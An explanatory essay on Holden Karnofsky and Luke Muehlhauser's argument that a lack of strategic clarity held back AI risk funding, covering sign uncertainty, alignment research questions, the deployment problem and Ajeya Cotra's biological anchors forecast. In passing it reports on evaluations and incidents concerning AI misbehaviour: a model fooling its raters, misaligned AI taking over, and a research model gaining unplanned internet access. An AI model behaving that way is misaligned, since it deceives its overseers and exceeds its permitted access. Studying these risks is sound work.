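# Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy on strategic clarity as a bottleneck in AI risk work

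## What is strategic clarity, and why did a major funder say it was missing?

In discussions of the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, strategic clarity means knowing well enough which goals would improve the outcome to commit large amounts of money and talent to them. Between 2020 and 2022, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, two senior figures at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that people working on those risks lacked it. The two had money to give away and thought AI might transform the world within decades, but for many of the obvious goals for a funder, they could not say whether success would help or do harm.

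Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which searches for charities with strong evidence behind them. Open Philanthropy, which takes bigger risks, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's profile of Karnofsky lists Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. Muehlhauser joined in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley that he had directed, and came to lead the grants on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Karnofsky left in 2024. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela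 Amodei, is his wife, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported. They were already married when he wrote the essays described below, including one on whether to help particular AI companies get ahead.

### Transformative AI and the "most important century"

Open Philanthropy aimed its AI grants at what it called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He said AI would probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly the cost of hiring people. Surveillance or weapons technology would also count if it became the main driver of a change that large. A system could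 therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

The other idea behind these grants is longtermism, the view that decisions should give heavy weight to their effects on the very distant future. The outcome that matters is decades away at best, so nobody can check a grant against it. The funder has to pick an intermediate goal, such as tighter regulation, and trust that reaching it will make the eventual outcome better.

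Karnofsky set out his reasons for caring so much about the outcome in a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. *The "most important century" blog post series*, his own summary, gives the argument as a chain of premises:

1. Enough technological progress could produce a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and lasts a very long time. It could be wonderful, terrible or something in between.
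2. That future could come much sooner than people expect, because AI could automate research itself.
3. AI of the relevant kind will probably arrive this century.
4. All this sounds too wild to believe, but the present is already a strange time. Economic growth at today's rate could not continue for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms to sustain it.
5. People alive now could therefore affect enormous numbers of future people, if they can work out which actions would help.

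The second premise rests on an argument from economic history. For most of the past, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead. Karnofsky argues that AI could restart it, because extra resources would buy more AI systems, which would have more ideas. He calls such AI PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He notes that in standard growth models, fully automating innovation sends productivity to infinity this century.

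In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put numbers on the third premise, estimating the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on a survey of AI researchers and on technical reports, many by Open Philanthropy staff. Outside specialists had reviewed most of the main reports, but no established field existed to test the overall conclusion, and he agreed with critics that the discussion was small and insular. He still thought it a mistake to wait for a consensus like the one on climate change, since building such a field could take decades and transformative AI might arrive sooner.

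Someone could accept every step in this argument and still not know what to do. The premises establish how much is at stake, but not whether it would be better for AI to arrive sooner or later, or who should build it. Karnofsky said that many of the available actions might make things better or worse, and that it was hard to say which. He closed the series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action, asking readers who were persuaded to take whatever robustly good steps they could find and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later. In *Implications of The Most Important Century*, which began a second series, he conceded that the first had offered relatively little on what anyone could do today.

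### Caution and competition

Karnofsky came closest to giving practical advice in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (September 2021), which describes two ways of looking at the problem that lead to conflicting recommendations.

In the "caution" frame, the main danger is haste. Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own objectives and push humans aside. The second worst is a world in which rival countries or coalitions, all with very advanced technology, race to expand or go to war. A negotiated settlement among them would be better, and the best outcome is enough coordination to put off irreversible steps while humanity decides what it wants. If this ranking is right, the useful work is to build trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and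 get AI companies to think hard before they publish or scale up their research.

In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops powerful AI first, because the leading country's government and the people running the leading companies could end up making decisions for everyone else. Someone who thinks this way might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up the companies whose leaders seem most likely to decide wisely.

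Each programme can undo the other's work. Funding a well-run company to move faster uses up time that safety researchers and diplomats need. A hawkish foreign policy meant to keep one country ahead weakens the trust that a joint slowdown would depend on. Persuading careful developers to slow down may let less careful ones take the lead. Actions don't reliably belong to one frame, either. Karnofsky points out that someone in the caution camp might favour moving fast now, so that one country gains a big enough lead to slow down later.

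He put serious weight on both frames and remained unsure which mattered more. He worried that the competition frame would win by default. People find it more stirring to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to avert an impersonal disaster, they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are, and speeding up AI is exciting and lucrative. These are reasons to distrust the competition frame's popularity, but they don't settle whether it is correct.

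Karnofsky thought that knowing how hard alignment is could do a good deal to settle the matter. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. If it is very hard, rushing is close to suicidal and caution should take priority. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they wish, so it matters a great deal who that is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically damage the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest fell everywhere in between. These answers are decent evidence that the specialists had not converged, though they are not a good measure of the true risk.

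Karnofsky did think some things were worth doing under either frame. He listed technical alignment research first, then the "pursuit of strategic clarity", efforts to make governments and societies more humane, and spreading these concerns among people who might one day work in AI companies or governments. He also wrote that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place would not let everyone breathe easy.

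### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser had described the same difficulty from a grantmaker's perspective in December 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He begins with a task force that two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded in 1991 to study what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the state collapsed. Its report helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to write the law under which the United States paid to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. He uses the example only to show that work on governing a technology can have a very large effect, and warns against treating AI risk as a copy of nuclear risk. One important difference is that there was little doubt that keeping Soviet warheads away from terrorists would be good, and the hard part was getting anyone to act.

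With AI, it was often unclear whether achieving a goal would be good or bad in the long run. Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative. In his first example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also shift AI development towards states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. In his second, faster AI progress in general could speed up economic growth and so make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, but it would also leave less time to develop and test technical and political safeguards. He was also unsure whether either goal was achievable.

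A footnote shows what this does to the value of a grant. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or $25,000 per unit. Now move 20 percentage points from "no effect" to a harm of the same size as the benefit:

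(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units.

Each unit now costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it buys half as much. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. That approach copes well with grants that achieve nothing, because they lose only the money. A grant that does harm also cancels out a success elsewhere. Open Philanthropy funded only work that met a minimum expected benefit per dollar, so halving that benefit could be enough to rule out a goal.

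The same figures can be used to estimate roughly what clarity would be worth, though Muehlhauser does not do this. If the funder could learn in advance whether the grant would do harm, it would make the grant only when it would not. The expected value would return to 40 units, and one time in five the funder would keep its million dollars. So in this example, learning whether the grant would help or harm is worth at least as much as the uncertain grant itself.

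The probabilities are invented, and Muehlhauser says the reasoning is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He had only his experience to judge how often real grants carry such a risk. He had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, including technical alignment research, though he did not think alignment grants were free of it. Open Philanthropy did support a few intermediate goals that he had come to think were good, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. It had no concrete list of these goals because its expectations about what would lead to what were still changing.

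### Three bottlenecks

A few months later, Muehlhauser wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), a franker account for readers who already shared his concerns. He stressed that the views were his own and not necessarily his employer's. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants to spend as fast as it wanted. He gave three reasons, each of which makes the others harder to fix.

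The first is a shortage of people who are sympathetic to longtermism and have the skills for AI governance. He guesses that only a few thousand people would call longtermism their main outlook. Most of the grants had therefore gone to people who did not share that outlook and may never have heard of it. A funder can still pay an expert on export controls to work on them, whatever the expert thinks about the distant future, as long as the funder knows that export controls are the right thing to work on.

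The second bottleneck was too little strategic clarity and too little ability to forecast. Open Philanthropy usually did not know which intermediate goals were worth the money, or even which were better than nothing. It could pay for research to find out, but there were few longtermists to do that research. Without knowing which goals to fund, it also could not make up for the shortage with outsiders. Outsiders could not easily take over the research either, because of the third bottleneck, the difficulty of defining projects. The angle a researcher takes depends on their purpose, so it is hard to define a project that will show which goals are good for the very long run when the person doing it is not thinking about the very long run.

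Muehlhauser's evidence for the second bottleneck comes from hundreds of hours he spent over several years discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. He found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm. The veterans disagreed about whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, and about how a catastrophe would most likely happen. There might even have been less agreement than a few years earlier, although he allows that this may be because the field had more veterans by then, and so more opinions. Outsiders can't check these private conversations, but the spread of answers in the survey Karnofsky cited also suggests disagreement.

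Muehlhauser distinguished a lack of strategic clarity from disagreement among experts. Open Philanthropy could put large sums behind a goal without a consensus, as long as it was convinced itself. But he thought consensus usually accompanies clarity, and that experts in this field disagreed because the fundamental questions were unresolved and evidence that would resolve them was hard to get. He found strategic agreement, or at least clarity, harder to reach in AI risk than in Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics. He advised individuals to make choices that would be useful in many scenarios, such as spending years building credibility in government or at an AI company, so that they could help once the strategy was clearer.

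Karnofsky made the broadest version of the claim in February 2022, when he wrote in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* that progress on the cause he ranked highest was, to a significant degree, "bottlenecked by high-quality research". He was responding to a belief he thought common among effective altruists, whose movement supplied much of this funding and talent, that plenty of people were already thinking about the big questions and that the real shortages were of money, power and connections. He estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on such questions at organisations with more than one person. Until better answers came, he expected relatively few well-aimed ways to use money or political influence to make transformative AI go well. His leading example was the question of how hard alignment will be. A good argument either way could direct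 a huge amount of money and talent, towards international coordination if alignment looks hard, or towards speeding up the most trustworthy developers if it looks easy.

Karnofsky wanted strategy research in addition to ordinary alignment research, in which people push forward a particular line of work that seems promising to them. He called this ordinary research "enormously valuable". He also thought money and influence were worth building up in the meantime, in the hope that people would later know what to do with them.

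## Which questions did Karnofsky want answered, and could research answer them?

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky listed eleven questions and explained how a good answer to each would change what people do. He thought a well-argued best guess would be enough if it gave funders a reason to spend money they were holding back.

Four of the questions concern alignment: how hard it is, which experiments would reveal that, which research to back, and what result would deserve a prize of $1 billion. Four more concern strategy. Karnofsky wanted to know how to compare the value of possible long-run futures, from utopia to a world run by misaligned AI. He asked whether it would be better for one country or company to build transformative AI first, or for it to arrive five years later. He also wanted a realistic picture of the transition going well,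 and advice for a company or government that is close to building such a system.

He grouped the remaining three questions under takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. At the fast extreme, a self-improving system takes only weeks to go from unimpressive to capable of taking over the world, and even a small organisation with a small lead could decide the outcome. At the slow extreme, the world has more than a decade of widely accepted warning, and the major countries stay roughly level. A funder who expects a fast takeoff should concentrate on alignment and on the few labs and governments likely to matter. A slow takeoff favours broader work, such as improving institutions. Karnofsky also asked which narrow uses of AI, such as persuasion or policing, might upend the world before more general systems exist. His last question was how longtermist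 funders should invest. They held tens of billions of dollars, so an extra percentage point of return each year for a decade could easily be worth more than $1 billion.

### How hard is alignment?

Karnofsky had already argued that the answer to this question would lead funders to favour either international coordination or backing the most trustworthy developers. He now proposed more precise versions, such as how long developers would have to delay transformative AI to bring the chance of a world run by misaligned AI below some chosen level. He also raised the possibility that research would find alignment intractable for systems built with deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. Funders could then pay for other approaches to AI and argue against further investment in deep learning.

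Karnofsky suggested that a researcher start by imagining that transformative AI was a few months away using existing techniques. The researcher would write down the literal steps a developer should take: what to train the system to do, which small experiments to run first, and what behaviour to wait for before going further. They would then estimate the probability that the plan would end in catastrophe and ask people who disagreed to explain why. Even a bad plan could be useful, because critics could attack particular steps.

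Karnofsky had more trouble with experiments. He admitted that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical result that would make him confident a system was safe, or change his mind much about how hard alignment is. In his deliberately naive example, researchers train a language model to give answers that hurried human raters find helpful, honest and harmless, then ask other raters to study its answers at length. If the careful raters also approve, that is some evidence that the training produced good behaviour rather than an ability to fool hurried raters. But a sufficiently capable system might fool the careful raters too. Karnofsky's method was to write out such weaknesses, design a better experiment and repeat, until optimists and pessimists agreed in advance on what a result would mean. If nobody could run the experiment yet, funders could pay forecasters to predict its result.

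### Comparative alignment and the billion-dollar prize

A funder who decides that alignment matters must still choose which alignment research to fund. Karnofsky thought much of the existing work fit comfortably into academic and engineering traditions but did not aim at the hardest parts of the problem. He suspected some of it had more to do with making commercial products impress their users. Other researchers were motivated by the risk of catastrophe, but even very intelligent outsiders could hardly follow what these researchers were trying to do.

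He was looking for research that addressed the hardest parts of the problem and that a competent newcomer could learn to do without first adopting an unusual worldview. He called the share of current work that qualified "vanishingly small", although there was a larger share that he was glad existed and would have funded. If someone clearly identified research that met both criteria, funders could build fellowships, conferences and grant programmes around it, and AI companies could hire for it. He thought funders could do little of this while the only guidance available was to work on AI safety.

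Karnofsky used the term "comparative alignment" for work that argues explicitly that some research agendas are more valuable than others. Researchers often defend their own approach in a section of a paper, but he knew of fewer than ten people, even counting part-timers, who made the comparison their main subject. He suggested imagining that each agenda had succeeded completely, then asking what experimental results it would have produced and how safe it would feel to release a powerful system whose alignment depended mainly on those results. Gaps that remained even in the best case would point to research nobody was doing. He did not think leading researchers should necessarily drop their work for this, since following their own intuitions might serve them better. He had in mind funders and people who wanted to contribute to an agenda without inventing one.

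The prize poses a harder version of the same problem. To offer $1 billion for an alignment result, a funder has to define the result precisely enough to judge entries and to keep someone from winning on a technicality. The result also has to be worth pursuing, because a prize that size would draw researchers and attention away from other work. A badly chosen target could do harm even if nobody won. Karnofsky therefore wanted the comparative work done first. He used the $1 billion figure only to illustrate how much a good target might be worth.

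### The AI deployment problem

The "AI deployment problem" is Karnofsky and Muehlhauser's term for the question of how and when to build and release powerful AI when it is unclear how safe it is and how close rivals are. Karnofsky's example is a company that is at least 95% confident it could build a "virtual scientist" by scaling up an existing system for three months. The virtual scientist could automate research and quickly produce extremely advanced technology. The company would need at least another year to be confident of aligning it, and has little idea whether its competitors are at the same point.

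The company could build the system and hope for the best. It could approach its competitors about slowing down, but would have to decide what to show them and what to ask for. It could go to its government, if it knew which part to approach and what help to request. Waiting is safe only if nobody less careful is about to finish, which the company cannot easily find out.

Karnofsky suggested writing many such scenarios, working out the best moves in each and looking for moves that recur. He tried this himself and ended up with a simple flowchart. The exercise drew his attention to information security, because keeping thieves from copying a trained system proved very important and very difficult in a wide range of cases. A funder can act on that years in advance. Other candidates were agreements between companies and governments made for specific purposes, and rules for deciding when research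 is too dangerous to publish. In early 2022 he knew of no plausible general proposal for what a company should do when it is close to transformative AI. At most a handful of people were trying to produce one within a year.

### Who could do the work

Given his estimate of fewer than 20 full-time people, Karnofsky thought a highly talented generalist with no background in AI or computer science could become one of the world's 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. He meant knowing the competing agendas and the arguments for them, not being able to advance any of them. If so, this was at least as much because few people had tried as because the subject was easy. One reader objected that a year was too short, because useful alignment work also requires understanding how researchers make AI more capable.

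Karnofsky thought most people were unsuited to these questions but could find out with little effort. He suggested that a candidate first try to picture spending a whole day on one of them. If they can, they read just enough to start, then set aside a day and see whether they can do at least two hours of concentrated work. The next stage is four weeks with about 60 hours of real progress, and the last is several months spent on a rough draft that argues for at least one useful point. Karnofsky expected most people to stop before the four-week stage, and none of the earlier steps requires quitting a job.

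Karnofsky also favoured research that directly addressed the question a funder wants answered. Some people with similar aims preferred to work on small pieces, such as a historical case study or a clarification of terms, which others might later assemble into an answer. Karnofsky called this reasonable, but saw advantages in the direct approach. Researchers who take it must keep asking whether a line of inquiry could change the conclusion, and so learn to abandon the ones that couldn't. A rough overall answer also shows others where detailed work would be useful. His example was biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 method of forecasting transformative AI by using quantities from biology to estimate the computation needed to train it. Cotra's report covered many subquestions briefly and some of them badly, and several of those became the subjects of later reports and debates.

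Muehlhauser's advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* seems to conflict with this. In most cases, he wanted would-be strategists to study many topics, talk at length with veterans and work in a key government or a top AI company before attempting this research. Otherwise, they could take on a narrow question chosen by someone who already had those advantages. A reader who raised the conflict under Karnofsky's post suggested that perhaps people can test their fit without much experience but would gain a lot from it when they do the work. Someone who replied largely agreed, but thought that several years inside key institutions weren't strictly necessary. This resolves most of the conflict, because someone can discover in a month whether they can think productively about the deployment problem, while a proposal for what a company should do will be better if its author knows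 how companies make decisions.

### Had years of trying brought any clarity?

A shortage of researchers is only a bottleneck if more of them would make progress, and Muehlhauser had doubts about that. He warned that several people, himself included, had spent years looking for strategic clarity, and it was not clear that anyone understood the situation much better. He credited some recent work with small gains, including forecasts of AI progress and studies of the semiconductor supply chain by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But whether a goal is good depends on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. To guide action, the work also has to be correct, thorough and convincing to other people.

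A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions was surprised by this account. He thought hardly anyone had tried, because a serious attempt would have produced lists of candidate goals, scenario plans and records of tabletop exercises, and he had seen very few of these. When he asked several research organisations about gaps in their field, they repeatedly told him that nobody was doing this kind of policy research. He had also found it fairly easy. He started with a goal he thought few longtermists would dispute, that key decision-makers should be well equipped to make good choices in a crisis, and derived concrete policies from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

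Muehlhauser replied that little of this work was under way at any given time, but that people had done a fair amount over the years without publishing it. It had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. People disagreed even about making governments better informed about AI policy, though some critics objected that it wouldn't matter much, not that it would do harm.

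The commenter had found goals that looked good to him, whereas Muehlhauser needed arguments that would persuade sceptics and justify spending large sums. Muehlhauser's record of failure is therefore relevant, but it is weak evidence that the questions are intractable. Outsiders could not read the unpublished work, so they could not tell whether the questions were too hard or the work wasn't good enough.

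Some of what the commenter found missing soon appeared. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance to take a survey, and 107 replied. According to *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI well, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive.

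The survey did little to show the public how far the field agreed. Its organisers left the results out of their announcement and at first gave a summary only to people who asked for it. By July 2023 anyone with the link could read the summary, though the organisers still expected readers to follow a policy on sharing its contents. Michael Aird, named as "MichaelA" in the announcement, gave one figure in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He said the AI risk specialists he and a colleague had surveyed saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2042, well before Karnofsky's 2060. Aird also said his team was compiling a database of concrete AI policy ideas for the US government because the field was so small that nobody had done it yet, which supports the commenter's claim of neglect.

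The survey had other limits. The organisers chose whom to invite, and more than half of those invited did not answer. Replies came in just before the release of ChatGPT, which changed what governments were willing to consider. The survey also collected opinions people already held, while Karnofsky wanted arguments good enough to change them.

Experts did agree about precautions. In 2023, for *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices. Majorities supported all but one, and support was especially strong for measures such as pre-release risk assessments and outside audits. But someone who wants a trustworthy company to hurry and someone who wants everyone to slow down can both support audits, so the result doesn't help settle the argument between caution and competition.

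By April 2023, Muehlhauser had become more willing to name goals. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, he recalled his earlier uncertainty and wrote, "Much has changed since then". He now tentatively favoured requiring licences to develop the most advanced models, tracking advanced chips, imposing strict information security and building ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. In 2020, he had given tighter regulation as his first example of a goal that might do good or harm. He still thought any of the twelve ideas could turn out to be harmful on further analysis, and said none had received enough scrutiny. He mentioned recent AI advances and a rapidly shifting political landscape, but did not credit a particular piece of strategy research with changing his mind.

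### The three questions in late 2026

Karnofsky had struggled to say what evidence would reassure him about how hard alignment is. In August 2026, Anthropic, which he had joined the year before, published a *Risk Report* that tries to assemble such evidence for particular models. The *Risk Report* argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unnoticed severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

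Outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of its reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, though only as a best guess. They gave limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

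This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much wider access to company data, again judged the catastrophic risk to be low. But METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Both reviews show that a leading developer could not demonstrate to informed outsiders that its training had worked, though neither measures how hard alignment is in general.

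For comparative alignment, there is now a rough measure of how well people and AI models judge safety proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the researchers estimated that humans would score 77%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two near chance and one below it. The human estimate suggests that experts share some standards for good safety research but still disagree fairly often. Karnofsky wanted an explicit argument for funding one whole agenda over another, which is much harder than picking the better of two proposals.

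AI companies now face the deployment problem in practice. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company described the rules it had since adopted. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and each model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

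These measures partly answer Karnofsky's question, since both companies now have some procedure for stopping. But they don't cover what a company should do if it needs a year and its rivals may not wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

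## What did Open Philanthropy's own investigations find, and did they guide decisions?

Open Philanthropy did some of this research itself. Its term "worldview investigation" meant research into a big, debatable question that its giving depended on, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The answers affect how much money AI risk should get compared with other causes, and how quickly to spend it. A funder that expects transformative AI in 2090 can let its money grow and wait for better opportunities, while one that expects it in 2030 has to work with the people and ideas already available.

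The best known of these projects is Cotra's (2020) biological anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Karnofsky later cited as an example of tackling a big question directly. Cotra called it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to post its key graphs on social media. Her technical advisers were the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

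### From a brain to a training bill

Cotra's main assumption was that existing techniques would probably produce transformative AI if a developer trained a large enough system on enough data. The date would then depend mostly on when someone could afford the computation, which she measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take, so she looked for comparisons in biology.

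Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative system would need ten times as many for each second of human-speed thought, based on how the AI designs of 2020 compared with evolution's. She then used the typical ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to estimate that the system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

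The cost of training follows from this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation for each second of experience and P is the number of parameters. The part in brackets is the number of training examples, where K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from existing models. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience a system needs to get one useful piece of feedback. This is about a second for a system that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that learns to run research projects.

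Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a system to master a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ FLOP per second and 3 billion parameters (P), and estimated that training would take 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, or about 65 billion. Multiplying the horizon, the FLOP per second and the number of examples gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, training would cost about $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

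She was most uncertain about the horizon. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and across that range the median compute requirement for transformative AI runs from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. She therefore split the brain-based estimate into three routes and added three others based on different biological quantities. Each route's weight is her probability that it requires the least compute of the routes that work.

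| Route | Biological quantity behind it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain's computing speed, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Parameter count matching the information in the human genome | 10% |
| Lifetime | Computation one brain does in 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
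| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The lifetime route got the lowest weight because it implied that developers could already afford transformative AI, or very nearly, even though neural networks had so far had little economic impact.

### From a bill to a date

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double about every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Her probability for a given year is the chance that someone could afford the required computation by then.

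Her figures for 2036 work out roughly as follows, if one ignores the levelling-off that she built into the curves:

- Spending doubles 5.5 times from $1 billion, reaching about $45 billion.
- A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and about 8 × 10¹⁸ in 2036, so the largest affordable run is about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- Sixteen years of better algorithms make each FLOP worth 40 to 256 FLOP from 2020. The run is therefore equivalent to between 1.5 × 10³¹ and 10³² FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

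That is about the median requirement for the short-horizon route, so that route contributes roughly half or more of its 20 percentage points. The lifetime route contributes most of its five. The evolution route contributes almost nothing, because it needs at least a billion times more computation. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's full model gave 18% for 2036 on her best-guess inputs, 2% on conservative ones and 45% on aggressive ones.

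Her best-guess median for when someone could afford the training run was 2052. Transformative AI could arrive earlier or later than that, but she thought the reasons for each roughly cancelled out and rounded the date to 2050.

Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for AI of this kind by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she no longer thought AI had to do almost all remote work, especially science. Automating most AI research would be enough, she now thought, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This also made short horizons more plausible. Another reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, though she had called her estimate optimistic in the original report.

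### Could biology say anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar estimate in 1988, using the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is little evidence of the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods. If the known ones would not succeed until the 2050s, he thought someone would probably discover a better one first.

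Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that Cotra had explicitly not made. He had already addressed sceptics more generally in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses they had raised. He valued the method for limiting the range of plausible dates but didn't expect it to identify the right one.

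Read this way, the report estimates when brute force would become affordable, and a better method could only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky's point about new methods therefore barely weakens the late end of the range. It is a serious problem for the low probabilities the model assigned to the next ten or fifteen years, which a reader could easily find reassuring.

### Which inputs were wrong?

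The forecast has done badly at its early end. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with figures for 2020 to 2025 from the research group Epoch AI. John Crox had used the same figures in a 2025 assessment of a later version of the model. Cotra was close on growth in spending and the falling price of computation, but she left out the length of training runs, which also increased.

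Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Over five years, her rate compounds to a roughly fourfold gain and the actual rate to a 243-fold one. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. The study's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would also have been much too low.

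Overall, effective computation, which is raw computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says that Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth, though her inputs for the years after 2025 multiply out to only about 2.4-fold. Someone could have noticed the problem sooner. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed Cotra's inputs and got a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

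The biological part, which attracted much of the criticism, affected the forecast less than it seemed to. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor for a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days. This gives some support to Cotra's choice of weights, although the highest and lowest anchors may have cancelled out by luck. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but as of early 2026 the main reason was faster progress within deep learning. The new paradigm he thought might overtake deep learning had not appeared.

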